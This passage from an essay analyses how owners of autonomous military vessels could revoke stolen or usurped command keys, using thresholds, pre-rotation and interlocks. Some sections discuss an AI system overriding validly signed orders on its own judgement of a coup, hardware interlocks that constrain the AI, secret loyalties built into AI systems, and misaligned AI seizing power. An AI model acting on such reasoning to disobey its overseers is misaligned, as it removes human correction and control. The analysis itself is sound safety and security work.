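If the thief also copies the private half of *K*₂, he can make the switch himself and commit the vessel to a third key of his own. The owner then can't take the vessel back by radio. If the owner loses the private half of *K*₂, nobody can replace *K*₁ without going on board.

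### The keys that locked websites out

Websites once had a similar mechanism. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), standardised in 2015, let a site send browsers the hashes of certain public keys and a period of validity. During that period, those browsers refused any certificate chain for the site that didn't contain one of the keys. This protected visitors even if a certificate authority issued a false certificate. The standard also required each site to list at least one backup key not yet in use, which committed the site to a successor.

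If a site lost all its listed keys, or replaced its certificate without checking the list, its regular visitors couldn't get in until the period ran out, and no certificate authority could help. Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, locked out returning readers this way in 2016. The period suggested in the standard as a reasonable balance, about 60 days, is as long as the vessel's entire patrol.

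An attacker could also use HPKP to cause the same lockout deliberately. After taking over a site for an hour, he could send visitors' browsers the hashes of his own keys, then demand a ransom from the owner. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would drop HPKP, citing the difficulty of choosing keys safely and low use, and removed it in early 2019.

Pre-rotation prevents the hostile lockout unless the thief also has the successor key, because only the holder of *K*₂ can make the next commitment. Under HPKP, whoever controlled the site could change the list at any time. Pre-rotation does not help with lost keys, however. A fleet owner with a handful of keys and written procedures should lose fewer of them than thousands of website operators would, but also has more trouble reaching a locked-out machine.

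The owner can reduce the risk by committing to several successor keys, as *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* allows, and stating how many of them must sign. Suppose each private key has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that these risks are independent.

| Successor keys | Chance that the owner can't make the switch | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
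| Two, either of which is enough | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, both of which must sign | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, any two of which must sign | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A plain backup key makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Requiring two of three keys reduces both risks by a factor of more than 30. These figures assume that each key is lost or stolen independently, but one fire could destroy all three if they are kept in the same building.

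### Licences that run out

In early 2024, two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published proposals for AI chips that stop working, or slow down, unless somebody renews a licence. The purpose was to enforce export controls. A government can refuse to let a company sell chips to certain buyers, but it has no hold on a chip after smugglers have taken it across a border. In the version called offline licensing, the chip needs no network connection:

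1. The manufacturer builds in the licensing body's public key and a counter that the chip's owner can't reset.
2. The licensing body signs a licence that names one chip and permits a certain amount of computation.
3. The owner loads the licence, by hand if necessary, and the chip verifies the signature.
4. The chip subtracts the work it does from the permitted amount, and stops or slows down when none is left.

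If the licensing body learns that a chip has been smuggled, it can stop issuing licences and wait for the existing ones to run out. A licence for 1,000 hours of full use runs out in 42 days if the chip runs continuously, but never runs out if the chip sits idle. That is acceptable for export controls, because an idle chip does no harm. Licences must also be small, because a buyer who can stockpile ten years' worth can get ten more years of use from the chip after the licensing body stops issuing them.

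Here the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. James Petrie (2024) designed a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip would need to verify its firmware, refuse older versions and have protected permanent memory. Petrie found public documentation suggesting that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, met all three requirements. He acknowledged that someone with the right equipment could still tamper with the hardware, though doing so to thousands of chips might be expensive. His 2025 design spreads thousands of small licence checks across each chip so that an attacker can't just disable one. The checks use random numbers to prevent the reuse of old licences, so the licensing body has to issue each licence in response to a number from the chip, though someone could carry that number there on paper.

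Neither of Petrie's papers reports a chip in commercial use. In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building any kill switch into its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit it. That objection has some merit, because anyone who stole the licensing body's private key could license any chip, and shutting the body down would eventually stop them all. The Chip Security Act, a US Senate bill from May 2025, would instead require exported chips to be able to verify their location.

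Such licences also conflict with what armed forces want from their suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. A navy could therefore hardly accept a vessel whose chips needed a manufacturer's licence to keep running, but it could issue the licences itself. On the patrol, a licence for a set number of engine hours would limit standing authority without a clock, but a vessel lying still off a foreign port would use very few hours and could keep its authority for a long time.

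### "If the government has been overthrown"

No counter or sensor can detect that a commander has joined a coup, though that may be when the owner most wants to end his key's authority. His signature stays valid, and he may have lawful-looking orders to back it up. White House policy defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority for a lawful objective. A machine can check whether a named person's key signed an order, but courts and legislatures may dispute for weeks whether the designation was proper and the objective lawful.

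Crewed vessels have faced a similar problem for decades. Each new British prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that a commander would first make a series of checks, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter's possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, placing the submarine under an ally's command, or using the commander's own judgement. The British system therefore combines an observed event with a human decision, so that it doesn't rely on the radio alone.

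An AI system could take the officer's role on an uncrewed vessel. It could weigh many weak signs together, such as news broadcasts, an unusual series of orders, or a target that makes no sense in the declared war, whereas a fixed rule covers only the cases its designer foresaw. It might also help guard against coups, which have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers, any of whom might refuse. A fleet that obeys every validly signed order removes that obstacle, and an AI system able to recognise a coup might restore part of it.

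The strongest objection concerns false alarms. Suppose that a coup occurs during one patrol in 1,000, and that the system detects 99% of coups but also wrongly detects one in 1% of ordinary patrols. Over 1,000 patrols it would correctly detect about one coup and raise about ten false alarms, so only about one in eleven of its revocations would be justified. To be right ten times as often as it is wrong, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 patrols. Testers would have to run some 30,000 ordinary patrols without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that rate. They could do so in simulation, but the result would then depend on how accurately the designers had predicted what real patrols look like.

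An isolated vessel also gets most of its evidence by radio, so an opponent can send it misleading evidence. A foreign navy could broadcast false reports of a coup to stop the vessel obeying its commander. The organisers of a real coup often seize the broadcasters first, and could hide the coup by keeping ordinary programmes on the air. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* lists several decisions that its preloaded rules can't cover, including interpreting rules of engagement and handling wholly new situations, and leaves them to people.

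If a vessel could do serious damage by disobeying, the objections seem stronger than the arguments in favour. They are weaker against letting the AI system take a milder step, such as refusing to attack while it keeps watch, because a false alarm would then delay one order instead of losing the owner a whole patrol.

### Instructions and interlocks

How reliably a rule is enforced also depends on where it is stored. The owner can write "accept no orders from this key after day 30" into the instructions of the AI system that runs the vessel. The system will probably follow this most of the time, but it might misread the rule or accept a plausible message that shore has extended the deadline. An intruder could also replace the software.

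The alternative is a separate device between the AI system and the engines or weapons, like the trusted component that enforces a heartbeat's time limit. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, every action has to pass through such a device, which blocks and logs whatever breaks a preloaded limit. The device can't be persuaded to waive a limit, because it doesn't process arguments. For the same reason, it can enforce only conditions it can measure or calculate, such as a date, a count, a position or a signature, and not a condition such as a coup, which nobody knows how to build a circuit to detect.

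An owner can combine the device's fixed limits with the AI system's judgement by letting the system narrow a key's authority but never extend or restore it. The device enforces the day-30 limit whatever the AI system concludes. If the system decides on day 20 that something is badly wrong, it can have the device block attacks from then on. A mistake or a break-in can then end the key's authority too early, but it can't keep a thief in control past the fixed limits. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* describes a similar one-way arrangement, in which a watchdog program lowers the machine's level of autonomy when it detects unusual behaviour. An opponent who deceives the AI system can still disable part of the vessel, much as he can by jamming its heartbeats.

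### Orders the vessel has already accepted

When a condition ends the command key's authority, the vessel refuses new orders from that key. Orders it accepted earlier, such as the thief's day 11 order to hold position off a foreign port until day 60, stay in force unless the owner has also specified what should happen to them.

A revocation list can help by giving the date of the theft. The internet's certificate profile by Cooper and colleagues has a field for this called the invalidity date, which is when the private key is known or suspected to have been compromised. It may be earlier than the revocation date, and the profile strongly encourages issuers to include it when they know it. The stolen command key was revoked on day 10 but has an invalidity date of day 9, so a vessel that receives the list on day 40 can keep the commander's order that arrived on day 8 and drop the thief's order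 from day 11.

A vessel that drops an order needs a rule for what to do next. If the thief's order replaced an earlier one from the commander, the vessel should normally go back to that one, so it has to store orders it is no longer following. But the commander's order may be out of date by then, for instance if it was to meet another ship on day 15 and that day has passed. A safer rule is to go back to the last order that is both trustworthy and still possible to carry out, or to the patrol plan if there is none.

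A preloaded condition does not supply an invalidity date. If a rule loaded before departure ends the key's authority on day 30, nothing on board shows whether or when anyone stole the key. The owner therefore has to decide in advance which earlier orders survive, and the decision should depend on why the authority ended. The vessel can reasonably keep its existing orders if the key only reached its end date, since that is no evidence of theft. But if it receives two conflicting orders with the same number, which is strong evidence of theft, it should treat everything the key has signed since the last confirmed contact with shore as suspect.

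Let *p* be the chance that the current order came from someone with no right to give it, *H* the harm of finishing such an order, and *L* the loss from abandoning a genuine one. The vessel should finish the order if

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the authority ended on a planned date and *p* is 0.1%, finishing is better unless the harm would be at least 999 times the loss. If it ended because of conflicting orders and *p* is 90%, finishing is better only when the loss would be more than nine times the harm. The owner can only guess at these numbers, but even rough guesses show that it would be a mistake to respond to every lapse in the same way.

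### Stop, return, hold or finish

The right response also depends on the type of machine and what it is doing when its authority ends. A ground robot that stops is usually harmless, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a ship that stops its engines can drift into the path of other vessels.

| What the vessel is doing | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a target | Stop the attack, then leave | Nobody can undo a wrong attack |
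| Following or blocking another ship | Break off, then return | Carrying on could start a conflict, and breaking off rarely costs much |
| Holding position off a foreign port | Leave for open water, then return | Its presence may itself be a threat |
| Avoiding a collision, or towing a boat | Finish, then return | Stopping halfway endangers people |
| Measuring the sea floor | Finish, if fuel allows | A thief gains little from it |
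| Waiting in an assigned area far from other ships | Hold until the plan ends | Moving uses fuel and may reveal its position |

Holding is the usual choice for spacecraft. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it enters a safe mode: it turns its solar panels to the Sun, switches off instruments and waits for instructions. This works because very little in space will collide with it or capture it. But a vessel at sea that waits in one place for weeks is easier for an enemy to find and board.

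Small drones that lose their radio link are commonly set to return home. This brings the machine back to people who can give it new keys, but an opponent who knows the route can wait along it, and one who can imitate satellite signals may be able to change the destination. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut the drone's link and used false signals so that it would land in Iran during its automatic return. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no independent evidence has settled which account is true. Either way, an owner who relies on automatic return needs a second way to check where home is.

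For weapons, the main public American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which has no specific rule for lost communications. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. However, the directive doesn't require a weapon that is still within its limits to stop just because the link has failed.

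The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive did have a rule for lost links. After losing communications, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. In the table's terms, the weapon could finish its last order but start nothing new. Such a rule limits what a machine does on its own initiative, but it gives little protection against a stolen key, because the machine would treat a target picked by the thief as one that an authorised operator had selected.

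The Department of Defense's directive now deals with lost links mainly through its definition of failure, which includes degraded communications, jamming and false signals. Designers must reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks to acceptable levels, though the directive states that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Only a preloaded condition could disengage or deactivate a weapon out of contact, but the directive doesn't require one. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms either, so it would apply to the patrol vessel only if the vessel carried weapons.

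These rules may have changed already or be about to change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated their latest update to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered a new update within 90 days, by early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described it as pending.

Some military writers would resist any rule that makes weapons stop whenever they lose contact. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that autonomous weapons matter more as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It places human judgement before deployment, when a person authorises the use of force. That is a fair reason to let a weapon finish its last order after an ordinary loss of link, which is no evidence of who holds the key. It is much less convincing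 when the person who authorised the force has since lost the right to command, because the owner then wants to undo the decision made before departure. An owner who accepts the argument can still give each attack order a short time limit, so that a weapon that hasn't found its target after, say, six hours abandons the attack regardless of who ordered it.

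## Who should hold the power to revoke?

A lawful government will want to revoke a usurper's command key, and a usurper will want to revoke the keys of officers who oppose him. The vessel will accept either revocation if it is signed with the right key, so whoever controls revocation may win a struggle for command of the fleet.

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI capabilities for itself.

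A fleet that obeys whoever holds its command key is openly loyal to the keyholder, so revoking the key ends that loyalty. Revocation doesn't work against a secret loyalty, because a machine built to serve someone else would ignore it.

A reader who commented on the report online thinks people who attempt such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it. If so, revoking the plotters' keys halfway through might achieve little, because the machines might no longer obey anyone's key. The reader gives no evidence about real systems, but the concern is a reason to decide before a crisis who can revoke keys.

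### The keyholder or a superior

The simplest arrangement is to let a key revoke itself, as the revoke flag does for the root keys of name servers. GNUnet's *REVOCATION* describes this method in a peer-to-peer network. The revocation message contains the public key, a signature by the matching private key, and a proof-of-work, the answer to a puzzle that takes much computing to solve but little to check. Each machine verifies the message, stores it and passes it to its neighbours.

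If whoever holds a key can revoke it, a commander who discovers a theft can do so without asking anyone. A thief who wants to command the vessel won't revoke the key, but one who only wants to leave the vessel without a commander can revoke it as soon as he has copied it. A commander who has joined a coup won't revoke his own key.

A superior can revoke the key of a commander who attempts a coup, but a superior who leads the coup can revoke the key of every officer who refuses to join. Dismissed generals could once appeal to their troops, but these officers cannot appeal to a vessel that has accepted the revocation, because it will reject their orders.

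Jormakka and Jormakka, in *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network*, accept this risk. They designed their scheme for a brigade headquarters that often loses contact with its issuing authority. The authority can transfer its powers to one person in the field, who can then revoke certificates and issue new ones. They concede that compromising this person would have "fatal consequences", but argue that commanders always have an important role in an operation. Their argument is reasonable for a brigade, whose superiors can step in once contact resumes, but much less so for the head of a government, who has no superior.

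### Three holders out of five

The owner can instead divide the power among several people. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, does this with its root keys. A machine accepts a change to the keys it trusts only if a minimum number of root keys, the threshold, have signed it. A fleet owner could use the same procedure:

1. The vessel leaves port with version 1 of a root file, which lists five public keys, A to E, and a threshold of three. It also lists the current command key.
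2. To change any key, the owner writes version 2.
3. At least three of the keys in version 1 must sign version 2, and so must at least three of the keys listed in version 2. A key that is in both lists counts towards both thresholds.
4. The vessel checks both sets of signatures and confirms that the version number is exactly one higher than its own. It then replaces the old file.
5. If the vessel has missed several versions, it checks them one at a time in order.

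The old keys' signatures show that the current keyholders approve the change. The new keys' signatures show that the new holders have working private keys. Without the new signatures, a typing error in the new list could lock everyone out of the vessel.

Suppose a thief copies keys A and B. The holders of C, D and E can sign a version 2 that replaces A and B with two new keys, F and G. Their three signatures meet both thresholds, so the vessel will stop accepting A and B when it receives version 2. Until then, the thief needs only one more key to take control.

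| What happens to the five keys | Can the lawful holders change the root file? | Can anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies two | Yes | No |
| A fire destroys two | Yes | No |
| A thief copies two and a fire destroys two others | Yes, with the three they still have | No |
| A fire destroys three | No | No |
| Three holders collude | No, only two are left | Yes, the three colluders |
| A thief copies three | Yes, if their version arrives first | Yes, if the thief's version arrives first |

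The case in the last row is particularly bad for a vessel out of contact. The thief and the lawful holders can each produce a valid version 2, and the vessel keeps whichever it receives first. If the thief's arrives first, every later version needs signatures from keys he chose. The Update Framework advises replacing the root keys through a separate channel then, and warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible".

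If each of the five keys has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1 in 100,000. Collusion is much more likely. If each holder has a 20% chance of joining a coup, and they decide independently, at least three will join about 6% of the time. They probably won't decide independently, especially if the coup leader appointed them all, in which case five holders are little better than one.

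### Voting by peers

Designers of networks without a central authority have let the members decide whom to expel. Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007), in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, consider networks of small radio devices, some of which an enemy may have captured and reprogrammed. In the usual scheme, a device loses its credentials once enough others vote against it. If one area has enough captured devices to carry a vote, they can expel every honest device there, then move on and do the same elsewhere.

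Jormakka and Jormakka's scheme for military headquarters includes a vote of this kind for when the issuing authority is out of reach. Each machine starts with a small trust score for every user and subtracts one when another user sends a "Doubt" message about that person. It ignores repeated doubts from the same sender. When the score reaches zero, the machine stops trusting that user's key. The authority, or someone it has authorised, can restore the score.

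The paper estimates that it would take between two and five doubts to block a user. An adversary would have to persuade or compromise that many people to block a valid user, which the paper calls a minor threat because it would take a lot of luck. It gives no measurements to support this. If the threshold were three, a spy who had already stolen three officers' keys could block a valid user without any luck.

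Moore and colleagues prefer to have members re-elect each other. A device must regularly collect approval from a minimum number of its neighbours or lose access. A neighbour that distrusts the device deletes the approvals it has stored for that device for future periods, so an attacker who later captures the neighbour can't recover them.

The five holders could keep a commander in post in the same way, by renewing his certificate each day. If three must sign each renewal, three who refuse can remove him within a day. He can't keep his post by preventing them from meeting or sending a revocation, because he needs their signatures. But a faction with three holders can also remove a lawful commander by doing nothing. The one-day certificates that protect the vessel against thieves therefore make it easier for a faction to disarm the fleet. The owner could let any one holder renew the certificate,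 so that a commander would lose his post only if all five refused, but then a usurper would need only one ally to stay in command.

### Accusers who give up their own credentials

In *Suicide for the Common Good*, Clulow and Moore let one member expel another immediately, but the accuser must give up its own membership to do so. A device that detects misbehaviour broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the accused. The other devices verify the signature and then refuse to deal with either of them.

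Making accusers give up their own keys is meant to deter false accusations. Suppose 20 commanders can revoke one another's keys, and a spy has stolen three of the keys. If three votes are enough to revoke a key, the spy can remove all 17 honest commanders, unless they find the stolen keys first. If one accusation is enough but the accuser's key is revoked too, the spy can remove only three honest commanders, and 14 remain.

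Clulow and Moore state five conditions for using the method:

- An attacker gains less from removing one honest member than from keeping a malicious one in the network.
- Honest members put the common interest first.
- Nobody has conclusive proof that everyone can check. If there were proof, an accuser wouldn't need to sacrifice anything.
- Honest members are unlikely to accuse each other by mistake.
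- Malicious members can easily make false accusations.

A chain of command often fails to meet the first condition. A spy who has stolen a lieutenant's key would gladly give it up to remove an admiral. Clulow and Moore say that members must be of similar value, but that the scheme could instead require several accusers to give up their credentials. Having to give up a key also deters a thief less than an honest officer, because the thief loses only a stolen copy, which he would probably lose anyway once somebody noticed the theft.

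Isolation weakens the method further. Moore and colleagues point out that if a network splits into parts that can't communicate, one malicious member can send a different accusation to each part. If ten vessels are out of contact with one another, a thief could use one stolen key to remove a different commander on each. When contact resumes, the vessels can compare the accusations and reinstate all but one of the victims, but by then the patrol may be over.

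Jormakka and Jormakka reject the method for military use because a soldier who revokes another's certificate loses his own communications and can't do his job. That objection is strong in the field but weaker for the five holders ashore, whose only task is to supervise the keys. One of them could give up a seat to revoke the commander's key, and the other four could fill the vacancy later.

### Should revoking be easier than appointing?

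The Update Framework uses the same threshold to remove a key as to add one, because both require a new root file. There are good reasons to make removal easier. A mistaken revocation leaves the vessel without a commander for a while, which is less dangerous than giving command to the wrong person. Revocation is also more urgent, because the thief can send orders while the holders look for a third signature. Choosing a successor can often wait.

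But a lower threshold for revocation also helps a faction. The table shows what a faction among the five holders could do under three pairs of thresholds, assuming that the threshold for appointing a commander also applies to replacing the holders.

| Holders in the faction | Three to revoke, three to appoint | Two to revoke, three to appoint | Two to revoke, four to appoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
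| Two | Nothing | Revoke, until the other three appoint a successor and replace the two | Revoke, and block any successor |
| Three | Take command | Take command | Revoke, and block any successor |
| Four | Take command | Take command | Take command |

Raising the threshold for appointments to four stops three plotters from taking command, but it also lets two plotters leave the fleet without a commander for as long as they like. The choice depends on whether the owner is more afraid of a fleet in the wrong hands or one that nobody commands. A country at peace might reasonably prefer an idle fleet to a coup, but a country under attack might lose a war because two officials refused to sign.

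Requiring two holders to revoke and three to appoint seems the best of these options for the patrol. Two holders can revoke a stolen key the night they discover the theft, even if they can't reach the others, and they can't stop the remaining three from appointing a successor. If three holders form a faction, the two honest ones can only delay a takeover, because the faction can appoint a new commander and replace them.

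### Revocation as a weapon

Easy revocation carries a serious risk. An enemy who has stolen two of the five keys could revoke every commander's keys across the fleet just before an attack, without having to give a convincing order. A faction could do the same while its supporters seize the capital, and the vessels would then reject lawful orders to intervene.

Being out of contact gives a vessel some protection, because a malicious revocation also has to reach it. But an enemy close enough to transmit can deliver one, and a faction that controls the issuing authority can simply stop renewing certificates.

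The owner can limit the damage by restricting what a revocation does. If it cancels only the command key, the vessel keeps its patrol plan and can still avoid collisions and come home. If the owner has also committed the vessel to a successor key before departure, another officer can take over without a new appointment. Two holders shouldn't be able to revoke the command key and the successor key in the same message, or the enemy could remove both commanders at once.

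Another option is to let each holder suspend the command key for two days, once per patrol, and require three holders to agree before the revocation becomes permanent. A holder who discovers a theft can act alone and has two days to get two others to agree. A faction of two could suspend the lawful commander's key for at most four days of the 60-day patrol.

This works well while the vessel can receive messages from shore. If it receives the suspension but not the decision that follows, it must either restore the key after two days, even though a thief may hold it, or reject the key for the rest of the patrol, even though the suspension may have been a false alarm. The owner has to choose before departure, and restoring the key is better unless theft is a greater danger than a faction that wants to disarm the fleet.

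### A court order against revocation

In July 2024 DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, discovered that it had left out an underscore when checking whether some customers controlled their domain names. The mistake was DigiCert's, but industry rules still required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that the revocations might temporarily disrupt websites and other services.

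One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites that American companies use to administer employee benefits. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that Alegeus sued for breach of contract in Utah on 30 July and obtained an order delaying the replacement of its certificates by up to seven days. According to the company's incident report to Mozilla (Rowley 2024, *DigiCert*), the court granted the order less than four hours before the 24-hour deadline. About an hour later, DigiCert decided to allow up to 120 hours for all the affected certificates. It had revoked all 83,267 web certificates by 3 August.

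The order protected only one customer, so it doesn't fully explain the delay for everyone else. DigiCert had also been talking to browser makers and other customers about the effect on critical infrastructure. A DigiCert representative later wrote that after the company made an exception for one customer, many others asked for one, and staff couldn't sort through the requests in time.

CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides for certificate authorities and browser makers, summarises the arguments. Alegeus argued that people might lose access to their healthcare accounts, that a delay wouldn't harm DigiCert, and that the whole problem was DigiCert's fault. On the other side, the court hadn't received all the contract documents, and industry rules require customers to accept that an authority may revoke immediately. The slides suggest requiring authorities to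 contest such orders, and perhaps publishing the names of customers who seek them.

In the discussion under Rowley's report, one participant argued that DigiCert could have avoided the affair by revoking the certificates before telling customers. Another wanted contracts to let DigiCert revoke at any time and for any reason. DigiCert's representative replied that certificate authorities shouldn't be allowed to revoke without a reason, because some had used the threat of revocation to keep customers.

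In the fleet's case, a day's notice would give a usurper time to find a sympathetic judge, so the holders should be able to revoke first and explain afterwards. But a commander wrongly removed by a faction needs somewhere to appeal. A court could review each revocation within a few days and order the holders to reinstate the commander, although a vessel that had received the revocation might not receive the reinstatement.

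To keep a short-lived certificate in force, a judge would have to order the authority to sign a new one, because an order not to revoke doesn't stop the old one from expiring. American courts are generally more reluctant to order someone to act than to forbid an action.

### Holding a key and having the right to command

The order delayed revocation because DigiCert's staff obeyed it. It changed nothing in the certificates, so a browser's signature check couldn't have detected it. Similarly, a vessel's check of three signatures can't establish whether the holders were still lawfully in office or were signing at gunpoint. Jormakka and Jormakka list threats, bribery and blackmail among the attacks that technical means can't remove.

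The owner can choose key holders whose signatures are better evidence of lawful authority. The five keys might go to the head of government, the defence ministry, the legislature, the supreme court and the armed forces. But if each key passes to whoever holds the office, a usurper can collect keys by filling offices. A head of government could, for example, dismiss the judge who holds the court's key and appoint a friend. Leaving each key with the person would avoid this, but officials whom the country has lawfully replaced would keep their power over the fleet.

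After a disputed election, two people may both claim the right to appoint the commander. If an appointment needs signatures from three of five key holders, any two groups of three share at least one member, so both appointments can be valid only if someone signs both. That prevents most conflicting appointments, but if three holders sign for the candidate whom the courts later rule against, the vessel will still accept that candidate's commander, because the signatures are genuine.
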